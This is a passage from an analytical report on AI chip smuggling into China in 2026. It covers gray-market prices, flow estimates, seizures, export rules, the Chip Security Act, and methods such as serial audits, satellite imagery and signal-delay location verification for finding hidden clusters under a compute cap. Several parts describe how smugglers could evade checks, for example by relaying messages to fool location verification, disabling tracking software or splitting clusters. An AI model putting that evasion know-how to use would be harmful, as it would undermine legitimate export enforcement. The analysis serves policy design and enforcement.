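| Date | B300 server in China | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | 4 million yuan, about $550,000 | TechNews |
| April 2026 | nearly $1 million | 快科技 |
| June 2026 | more than 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million | 快科技 |
| Early November 2026 | $2.8 million | Downing |
| Late November 2026 | up to $3.4 million | Ferreira |
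| Early December 2026 | $3 million | 方 |

James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, reported in June that older chips had also become more expensive, with servers containing five-year-old A100s tripling in price to as much as $82,000.

A price can rise because supply falls or because demand grows. If $P$ is the price, $\varepsilon$ the elasticity of demand (how strongly buyers cut back when the price rises) and $D$ the growth in demand at any given price, the flow changes by

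$$\frac{Q_2}{Q_1} = D \left(\frac{P_2}{P_1}\right)^{-\varepsilon}.$$

The next table uses this formula to estimate the total for 2026, assuming that demand did not grow ($D = 1$) and that prices changed at a constant rate between the reports, ending at $3 million. One column starts from Epoch's 2025 average of 40,000 H100e a month, and the other from half that, in case the trade had already slowed by December 2025.

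| Elasticity of demand | Starting at 40,000 a month | Starting at 20,000 a month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 310,000 H100e | 155,000 |
| 1 | 210,000 | 105,000 |
| 1.5 | 150,000 | 75,000 |

These numbers are rough because nobody has measured the elasticity, brokers quote higher prices than they get, and demand for AI computing almost certainly grew, which would raise every figure in the table. Still, a flow as large as in 2025 looks very unlikely by the end of 2026. Matching it with B300s would take 24,000 servers a year, at a cost of $72 billion at December's price. By comparison, the two million H200s that Chinese companies had ordered by January would cost about $54 billion at the $27,000 each that IFP reports.

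Seizures confirm that somebody is still shipping servers through Malaysia. Officials there stopped 72 servers in June and 30 in October. A Malaysian official said the June shipment's papers listed the country as a transit point to get around restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Fortune reported that the October servers were going from one Asian country to another. Their declared value works out to about $407,000 each, roughly the American price of a B300 server. The 102 servers would amount to a day or two of smuggling at the 2025 rate and about two weeks under Grunewald's forecast, so the seizures are compatible with both.

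Other records add little about volume. In November, WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* found Chinese companies offering to send restricted chips on to Russia. One of the companies said it got the chips from Malaysia. So a few of the chips that reach China may leave again. Repeating Juniewicz's comparison of Chinese and Malaysian trade records with 2026 data would show whether the gap between them has shrunk.

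### Grunewald's forecast

Grunewald's central forecast for 2026 is 20,000 B300-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 2,000 to 100,000. At 2.5 H100e each, that is about 50,000 H100e, with a range of 5,000 to 250,000. Epoch's figure covers a different year, so both could be right if the trade collapsed between the two years.

Losing the two largest known schemes would not be enough to explain a fall to 50,000 H100e. Even if all 252,000 H100e in the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases had reached China in 2025 and nobody replaced them, Epoch's median would still leave 228,000 from other routes. Those routes would have to shrink by 78% to bring the total down to 50,000. That could happen if frightened server makers and new permit rules reduced supply through all of them at once, or if they were never as large as Epoch's model implies. A forecaster who put the 2025 total at 250,000 would need a much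 smaller fall to reach 50,000.

The price calculation gives totals between 75,000 and 310,000 H100e, all above Grunewald's central figure but mostly within his range. The most plausible total for 2026 seems to be roughly 100,000 to 250,000 H100e, with a much lower monthly rate in December than in January.

The fall would be less steep measured in agent work than in H100e. If a B300 does the agent work of 13 H100s, 20,000 B300s would do the work of 260,000 H100s, which is between an eighth and a fifth of what the chips smuggled in 2025 can do.

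A flow of 50,000 H100e a year might not even maintain the existing stock, because chips fail. Keeping a stock of 660,000 H100e level would take 66,000 a year if a tenth of the chips fail each year, and 220,000 if a third do. On Grunewald's central forecast, the amount of working smuggled hardware in China would have shrunk this year at either failure rate.

### Licensed sales, Beijing's limits and prosecutions

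IFP estimates that American rules would allow sales of 787,000 to one million H200s. Their combined peak arithmetic would roughly equal two years of smuggling at the 2025 rate. Licensed H200s would also be much cheaper. At $3 million a server, a smuggled B300 costs $375,000, or about $29,000 for each H100's worth of agent work. A $27,000 H200 does the work of 1.4 to 2 H100s, so the same work costs $14,000 to $19,000. If Chinese companies could buy as many H200s as they wanted, most would have little reason to pay today's gray-market prices, except perhaps for models that run badly on older servers.

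So far, Chinese buyers have had little chance to buy H200s lawfully. Nvidia had made about 250,000 new H200s by early March, then reportedly halted production while it waited for Beijing to approve imports. Later that month, Jensen Huang said production would restart. *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* (Fadilpasic, 2026) reports that the first small shipments to China came only around September, after months of almost no sales. In November, American conditions were still complicating approvals and Beijing was reportedly hesitant to buy, according to *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (China Money Network, 2026). If smuggling fell during 2026, lawful H200s therefore can't explain much of the fall, though they could cause one in 2027.

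When Beijing blocks imports of H20s or delays H200s, companies that want Nvidia hardware have to turn to smugglers or rent abroad, but closer inspection of imports also catches smuggled servers. James named both a customs freeze and the smuggling crackdown as causes of June's price rise. Chinese officials are also pushing buyers towards domestic chips, and 方 cites a Reuters report that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have begun to shift their 2027 hardware budgets towards them. Large companies with a workable Chinese alternative would probably leave the gray market before small ones.

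Prosecutions reduce supply by removing companies that can place billion-dollar orders and by making server makers warier of similar orders. They also raise profits for the remaining smugglers. In December 2025, a smuggler could buy a B300 server for $400,000 and resell it at a margin of about $150,000. The margin is now around $2.6 million, before bribes, freight and brokers' fees. Profits like that will attract new smugglers, and some will find a supplier with weak checks.

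Of the three, enforcement had the most effect in 2026. Prices rose sharply while customers struggled to find servers, and if extra demand alone had raised prices, resellers should have been selling more. In 2027, Beijing's decision on H200s may matter more than any court case. A later American decision could matter even more, since President Trump has said the United States might allow Blackwell sales to China in two or three years, once newer chips are available.

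### Frontier fleets grow faster

Even if smuggling continued at its 2025 pace, it would fall behind lawful growth. The computing power of new AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Bogaart and colleagues describe this as a slowdown from 2023, when quarterly additions grew about sixfold. Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100 chips in one quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate, Broadcom ships as much computing power every 22 days as smugglers moved in all of 2025.

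OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. If $S_0$ is the diverted stock at the start, $f$ the yearly flow, $F_0$ the developer's fleet and $g$ its yearly growth factor, the ratio after $t$ years is

$$\frac{S_0 + f t}{F_0 \, g^t}.$$

If the stock of diverted chips starts at 660,000 H100e and grows by 480,000 a year, while OpenAI's fleet quadruples from 1.74 million, the ratio of diverted capacity to OpenAI's falls from 38% to 16% in one year. With Grunewald's figure of 50,000 a year, it falls to 10%. To keep the ratio at 38%, smugglers would have had to bring in almost 2 million H100e in 2026, four times the 2025 estimate.

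The diverted stock falls behind faster in agent work than in raw computing. Worldwide capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing grew 2.6-fold, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, so the average unit of computing could do about 1.8 times as much agent work. Smugglers mostly move eight-chip servers, which miss the gains from linking 72 chips in a rack. At the end of 2025, the diverted stock could do about 15% to 21% as much agent work as OpenAI's fleet. If OpenAI's hardware improved at the worldwide rate and the mix of smuggled chips stayed the same, that figure would fall to 4% or 5% a year later, even if smuggling continued at its 2025 pace.

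### A scenario: a cap stops registered growth

A cap that froze registered fleets would remove the main reason the ratio is falling. The next table shows a scenario, not a forecast, in which OpenAI's fleet quadruples during 2026 to 7 million H100e and a cap then freezes it. The last row assumes no cap and a fleet that continues to quadruple every year.

| Diverted stock as a share of OpenAI's fleet | End of 2026 | One year later | Two years later |
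| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cap, 50,000 H100e smuggled a year | 10% | 11% | 12% |
| Cap, 480,000 smuggled a year | 16% | 23% | 30% |
| No cap, 480,000 smuggled a year | 16% | 6% | 2% |

At the 2025 rate of smuggling, the ratio would return to 37% after three years. If registered developers could use only 5% of their chips for research on more capable models, OpenAI's allowance would be about 350,000 H100e. Smugglers would bring in more than that every nine months at the 2025 rate, but would need seven years at Grunewald's rate. Whether the 2026 slump lasts therefore matters a great deal for a cap.

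A cap might well end the slump. Enforcement has raised prices by making servers harder to get, and buyers have bought fewer as a result. Under a cap, demand would rise because a hidden chip could do research that no registered chip was allowed to do. That would raise both the price of servers and the number bought.

Supply would depend on how the cap worked. A limit on how developers use their chips wouldn't stop factories from making more. If production continued, registered companies would have less use for the new chips, and sellers would look for other customers, as the owners of those thousands of B300s did in November. Smugglers' margins would grow because legal prices would fall while hidden chips became more valuable. An agreement that also limited production, or tracked every chip from the factory onwards, would instead reduce the supply available to smugglers and could leave them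 with little to buy.

Stockpiling could do the most damage, because it would happen before the cap took effect. Traders may have rushed to beat the May 2025 permit deadline, and buyers can place large orders quickly. Within about two months of Trump's announcement that Nvidia could sell H200s to China, Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million of them, equal to over four years of smuggling at the 2025 rate. BIS gave the market only three days' notice of its November rule, but governments would need longer than that to negotiate an international cap. If smugglers tripled their 2025 pace during six months of talks, they would bring in 720,000 H100e, more than Epoch's median estimate for 2024 and 2025 combined.

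## Whether unregistered chips could be found and counted under a cap

Whoever enforces an inference cap needs to know which AI chips exist, where they are and what they run. Chipmakers know how many they have made, so the world total is fairly certain. The chips' locations are much less certain. Epoch AI could link 15.7 million of 20.2 million leading chips to the companies that own them, but knowing who owns a chip doesn't establish where it is. Outsiders know least about what the chips run. The same H100 can serve customers in the morning and do AI research in the afternoon, with the same model and software. Even tools for telling training from inference have not got far beyond prototypes, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper about how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI.

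If a cap forbids anyone to operate a large group of chips outside the register, an unregistered group of that size breaks the rule whatever it is running. An enforcer may therefore not need to know what hidden chips are used for, but would still have to find them, which is the hard part.

### Finding chips that smugglers have already moved

A search for unregistered chips could start with a list of serial numbers and first buyers. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe how chips move from Nvidia through server makers and a few large distributors to many small resellers. They suggest that auditors trace a random sample of chips through invoices, transport documents and warehouse receipts. They rate this method's effectiveness as low because smugglers can forge documents and tracing resale abroad requires help from foreign companies and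 governments.

Sales records can show that a single server is missing, but not where it went. They are more useful for choosing which firms to inspect, such as one that buys far more servers than its data centers could power, as Company-1 allegedly did.

Inspectors can identify individual chips if they know the address. In response to the dummy servers in the Supermicro case, Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether machines work, look for tampered labels and check the identity of the people showing them round. Better still, inspectors could check a powered-on chip's identity using its built-in cryptographic key, a test that a dummy with a copied sticker would fail. Video inspections cost less but are easier to fake, especially now that AI can generate a convincing live feed. An auditor can make faking harder by asking staff to open a particular rack or hold up a code.

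An inspector doesn't have to check every chip. If a fraction $p$ of a company's chips is missing, a random sample of $n$ will include at least one missing chip with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If half the chips are missing, an inspector who samples five has a 97% chance of finding that at least one is missing. If only 1% are missing, the inspector needs to sample about 300 for a 95% chance.

Avellar and Grunewald propose a way to take such samples without visiting. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. A chip in Shenzhen would be hard to return to Bangkok in time. The burden on honest owners seems small. In a study the paper cites, operators of 1,056 A100s and H100s replaced about 0.45% a year because of failures. At that rate, a company with 80,000 chips already removes about 360 a year, more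 than the 300 in the example. But BIS would first need a central registry of chips and their owners.

Inspections and return requests can show whether declared chips are still where they should be, but they can't find a warehouse that nobody declared. The International Atomic Energy Agency had this problem in Iraq, where it relied heavily on inspecting particular facilities and failed to detect a secret nuclear weapons program in the late 1980s.

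People who work at undeclared sites may be the best source of information about them. The CNAS proposal to pay informants a share of the penalties would help most with large clusters, because more people know about them. If each person who knew about a site had a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, a server room known to five people would have about a 10% chance of being exposed that year, and a data center known to 100 would have about an 87% chance. The 2% figure is invented, and the real chance would be much lower in a country whose government punished informants.

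Customs data show chips moving across borders but not the clusters they end up in. The $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian records suggests where to look but doesn't identify a building. Individual companies' import records are more useful, and helped reporters investigate firms that had bought thousands of servers. These records reveal single servers only when the paperwork names the chip, as it did for the shipments that C4ADS found.

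Large sites also need a lot of electricity. At 1.25 kilowatts per chip, a batch of 200 draws roughly as much as a large supermarket. A holding of 50,000 H100e with the same mix of chips as the whole diverted stock would have about 35,000 chips and draw about 44 megawatts. If the owner keeps all the chips in one place, the site needs a substantial grid connection and a lot of cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph. Barnett suggests using satellite images and analysis of power infrastructure to check sensitive sites that inspectors can't enter.

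Neither method shows what the electricity is for. A cryptocurrency mine or an ordinary data center can look much like an AI cluster, and 800 smuggled chips inside a lawful 100-megawatt data center would add only 1% to its load. The sizes in this table are rough inferences from the figures above, not tested limits.

| Method | Smallest cluster it could plausibly catch | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
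| Sales and serial records | One missing server, if somebody audits the buyer | Doesn't show where the server went |
| Inspections and return requests | One server at a declared site | Misses undeclared sites |
| Whistleblowers | Usually thousands of chips, smaller groups by luck | Depends on someone being willing to talk |
| Customs data | Thousands of servers bought by one importer | Smugglers can mislabel goods |
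| Electricity records, with the host government's help | About 1 megawatt, or 800 chips | Other businesses use power too |
| Satellite images, including heat | Tens of megawatts, or tens of thousands of chips | Owners can split up or disguise a site |

A typical gray-market lot of 200 or 300 chips, installed in an undeclared server room, would probably escape all of these unless somebody talked.

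### Location verification by signal delay

New chips could make the job easier if they could prove roughly where they were. In delay-based location verification, a trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends a chip an unpredictable message. The chip signs a reply with a secret key that no other chip has, and the landmark measures how long the exchange takes. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200,000 kilometres a second. If the reply arrives after $t$ seconds, the chip can be no farther away than

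$$d = \frac{200{,}000 \times t}{2} \text{ kilometres}.$$

The division by two accounts for the round trip. If a landmark in Singapore gets a valid reply after 5 milliseconds, the chip must be within 500 km. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. Radio signals can travel about one and a half times as fast as signals in fiber, but that would extend the limit only to 750 km. The chip is therefore outside China, provided the key is still inside it.

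A slow reply is harder to interpret, because a busy network can delay a reply from a chip that is where its owner says it is. The verifier therefore has to accept some slow replies, and a smuggler can exploit this by relaying messages between a chip in China and an approved site abroad. Each extra millisecond the verifier allows lets the smuggler put the chip about 100 km farther away. CSET puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China but not to find a particular building.

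Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as highly effective and not invasive. They cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the chips' firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks, and note that a basic version has already worked on H100s. They also write that an attacker could get around it by manipulating network delays or taking over a landmark. The method can't work while chips are in a warehouse or on a plane, so it wouldn't catch diversion in transit until the owner failed to bring the chips online.

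*5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, November 2026) describes a design that shortens the distance over which replies could be relayed undetected. It puts a 5G radio inside the chip's package and connects it to a private cell at each approved site, run by a telecoms company rather than the chip's owner. In simulations, the spread of honest reply times fell to 2.6 milliseconds, so a relay of about 260 km could still go undetected. The verifier rejected every reply relayed from 300 km away, whereas with ordinary 5G it could do so only when the relay was 2,000 km long.

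Each successful check also gives the chip a short lease to keep computing. If the lease runs out, the chip stops until it passes another check. A compliant chip that misses one check therefore loses little time, while nine or more misses in the last 1,000 checks mark a chip as suspicious. The design has been tested only in simulation. Rajaraman and colleagues modelled a single device in an otherwise idle cell and did not simulate some parts of the system. The design also assumes that nobody can tamper with the chip's package.

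Without a lease, a smuggler can refuse to answer and the chip will keep working. The verifier then learns that the chip is missing but not where it is. Barnett therefore wants future chips to work only if they can securely prove their location.

Location verification would do little about the 660,000 H100e in Epoch's median estimate. Some existing chips could run location software after an update, but their owners would have to install it, and those with smuggled chips have good reason not to. Verification can slow the growth of the hidden stock, but the existing chips will keep running until they fail or become obsolete.

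### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia already has a tool of this kind, Fleet Intelligence, which it introduced in 2025. Customers can use it to prove the identity and location of their chips. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the resulting records feed BIS audits. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would make the tool mandatory outside the United States for "neoclouds", companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, but it gave no starting date. It had already required cloud companies in Southeast Asia to join a monitoring program to be official partners, according to a report covered in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

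Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, about half a percent of the 20.2 million that Epoch counted. The new requirement should raise that number a lot, and it applies to companies like Megaspeed. But a front company that claimed to be buying servers for a bank or a university would seemingly not have to use the tool. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that the operator installs this kind of software and can disable or remove it. Nvidia would then have to notice that the software had stopped reporting and investigate. Nvidia says it will keep checking customers' sites after shipment (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

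The Chip Security Act would require such checks. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia staff had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this" but never put it in writing.

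The bill is not yet law, but its prospects are good. In mid-November House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a consensus on limiting chip exports was growing (Reuters, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed to attach the bill and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. One of the other chip bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

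How much the Chip Security Act would help depends on choices it leaves to the Commerce Department. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a self-described non-expert, quotes the March text. That text gives the department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, and periodic audits would count as one. Rehman objects that "periodic" does not mean random or unannounced. If Commerce chose only scheduled audits, it would be relying on the kind of inspection that Company-1 allegedly fooled.

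Even with a better choice, the requirement might not begin until December 2027. Another year of smuggling at the 2025 rate would add 480,000 H100e to the stock, though the current rate is probably much lower. The law would also cover only chips that leave the United States, and an inference cap would need similar information about the much larger number that stay.

### The export rule of 19 November 2026

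BIS has already closed one large gap. Until November, it generally enforced destination-based licence requirements only if the customer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in China or certain other countries, according to its guidance of 31 May (BIS, 2026). A front company that hid its Chinese owner could therefore appear not to need a licence.

The new rule restores many of the older licence requirements and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It covers transfers within those countries as well as exports to them. It does not add Taiwan, where prosecutors have described another smuggling route.

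The rule also covers remote access. Controlled chips anywhere in the world need a licence if the seller knows they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or ultimate parents in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a total processing performance of 12 million, which is about 760 H100s (at about 15,800 each) or 300 B200s. Operators can't avoid the rule by splitting the chips among sites that work together as one. The rule also applies if a data center takes on Chinese customers later.

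There are several exemptions:

- Buyers in the five countries don't need the new licence if they or their ultimate parents have their headquarters in the United States, although the exporter has to report the transaction.
- Remote access below the threshold doesn't trigger the remote-access control.
- Some shipments already on their way had 30 days to arrive.
- There is also an exception for commercial recommender systems.

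Data centers that were already providing significant computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". BIS could learn of some large clusters this way, since operators who want more chips have a reason to come forward.

License applications and exporters' reports could start a register, but an inference cap would need a much more detailed one. The remote-access threshold is 47 times the limit of 16 H100e in the treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted. About 200 B300s fit under the threshold, and they could run about 6,000 DeepSeek V4 Pro agents at the rates in Artificial Analysis's test, adjusted for eight-chip servers. A Chinese developer could rent that much computing at each of several unconnected data centers without exceeding the threshold at any of them.

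BIS also has to process the applications and check that they are accurate. Its total budget was $191 million when CNAS wrote about it, and the administration has requested $450 million for fiscal year 2027. Avellar and Grunewald say even that wouldn't fully close the gap in its resources. They blame outdated technology as well as the small budget, so they favour methods that need few extra government staff.

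Staff are the main problem for inspections. If the 3.36 million chips that belong to smaller or unknown owners were in groups of 500, they would occupy about 6,700 sites. A team inspecting two sites a week would take 67 years to see them all, so visiting each site once a year would take 67 teams. An international agency could manage that, but it would be a huge new task for BIS, a small bureau that also controls many other goods. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that private auditors accredited by BIS do some of the work, though no accreditation system exists. By comparison, the landmark servers for location verification would cost at most 3% of the requested budget.

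More checking also slows lawful business. Richard Rudometkin, a vice president at an American server company with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that customers who had already passed screening now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". But he said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped it get licences.

### How much hidden computing a limit can tolerate

No register will include every chip, so the designers of a cap have to decide how many unregistered chips they can tolerate. Verification proposals usually assume that small clusters don't matter much because they can't compete with the frontier. The arithmetic supports this assumption for training. Barnett says that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train. If 10,000 chips take three months to train a model, 16 chips of the same kind would take 156 years.

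The difficulty is that better algorithms keep reducing the amount of computing needed. Barnett cites estimates that the computing required to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a project needs $C_0$ chips today and efficiency improves by a factor $g$ each year, then after $t$ years it needs

$$C_t = \frac{C_0}{g^t}.$$

The table applies this to a project that needs 10,000 chips today.

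| Yearly improvement | Chips needed after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time until 16 chips are enough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3-fold | 3,300 | 1,100 | 370 | 5.9 years |
| 10-fold | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 2.8 years |
| 60-fold | 170 | 3 | 1 | 1.6 years |

A threshold that is very safe today could therefore be useless in two years or adequate for five. How long it stays safe also depends on the cap. If the cap slows automated research, algorithms should improve more slowly, and the safe threshold should fall more slowly too. But human researchers would still publish ideas that anyone with hidden chips could use. Barnett argues that governments would also need to restrict some research to restrain AI progress for more than a few months.

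Developers are getting better at training one model across small clusters at distant sites, so the combined size of hidden clusters may matter more than the size of each one. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the permitted size, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Each measure would make the rules more intrusive, and a skilled operator might be able to disguise the traffic.

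Inference is harder to restrict than training, because a model that took 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. If a model is dangerous enough that even one uncontrolled copy could cause a catastrophe, a limit on large clusters won't contain it. Barnett concludes that governments should prevent the training of such models, because controlling inference afterwards could be "prohibitively difficult". The treaty he builds on would allow inference with existing models and concentrate on preventing new training.

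That is a serious objection to relying on an inference cap alone, but it applies most strongly to models that are dangerous even as a single copy. A cap on automated research is meant instead to limit the total amount of research. Sixteen H200s could run about 22 DeepSeek agents, while OpenAI's 5% allowance, based on its 2025 fleet, could run about 1.1 million. It would take about 50,000 such clusters to match the allowance. A few hundred would hardly affect the pace of research, unless their agents were far better than everyone else's.

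This suggests setting the tolerance as a share of the lawful research allowance. If governments decided that no hidden operator should have more than a tenth of OpenAI's allowance, the limit would be 8,700 H100e, or about 6,000 chips of the usual diverted mix, drawing 7 or 8 megawatts. The host country's electricity company would probably notice that load at a single site, but a foreign satellite analyst might not, and the operator could divide the chips among 30 server rooms of 200 each. The median estimate of the diverted stock is 76 times the limit, so the enforcer would have to find most of the chips or be confident that their owners weren't cooperating.

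Small hidden stocks are therefore probably tolerable under a cap that lasts a year or two and aims only to slow research. Barnett's pessimism seems better justified for a long ban on dangerous models, because one determined buyer could plausibly hold 50,000 H100e, which is within the range of computing he gives for training a frontier model.

### Governments that count the chips and governments that shelter them

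China's government could find smuggled chips much more easily than an American agency could. Power contracts and leases would expose most of the large clusters, and gray-market brokers' customer lists would lead inspectors to many of the small server rooms that satellites can't detect. Beijing could also offer owners legal title to any chip registered before a deadline. Registration would work best before the cap, since the cap would make hidden chips more valuable.

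Washington would still need a reason to believe the count. American officials could check it against a list of diverted chips' serial numbers, taken from sales records and criminal investigations. They would keep the list secret until China had submitted its register, then compare the two. If the register contained 80% of the listed chips that were probably in China, it might contain about 80% of the diverted chips overall. The listed chips would mostly come from large schemes, so the register's coverage of small lots could be worse. Even so, China couldn't safely leave out a large cluster without knowing which chips were on the list.

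Military sites would be harder to inspect. Both governments may be unwilling to let foreign inspectors into a secret data center, and each would suspect the other of hiding chips there. Barnett notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. He thinks world leaders are unlikely to accept such inspections for AI today but might if they came to fear a catastrophe.

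If China stayed outside the cap or sheltered chips from it, foreign inspectors would lose access to nearly everything that makes small clusters visible, though they would still have satellites, intelligence agencies and sales records from outside China. Even if they found every smuggled chip, two-thirds of the computing in the country would remain outside the cap. ChinaTalk's figures put China's lawful imports and domestic chips at 1.36 million H100e, about twice Epoch's median estimate for smuggled chips.

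A smaller country could shelter a single large holding. Barnett thinks that economic or diplomatic pressure, or the threat of force, might deal with a few such countries if they didn't have too many chips. Members of the agreement could also cut off new chips and spare parts and wait for the old ones to fail. If a tenth fail each year, half the stock would still be working after six and a half years. If a third fail each year, half would be gone in less than two years. But waiting may not be enough, because better algorithms could offset the losses. If they tripled what each remaining chip can do every year, the stock's effective capacity would still double annually, even with a third of the chips failing each year.
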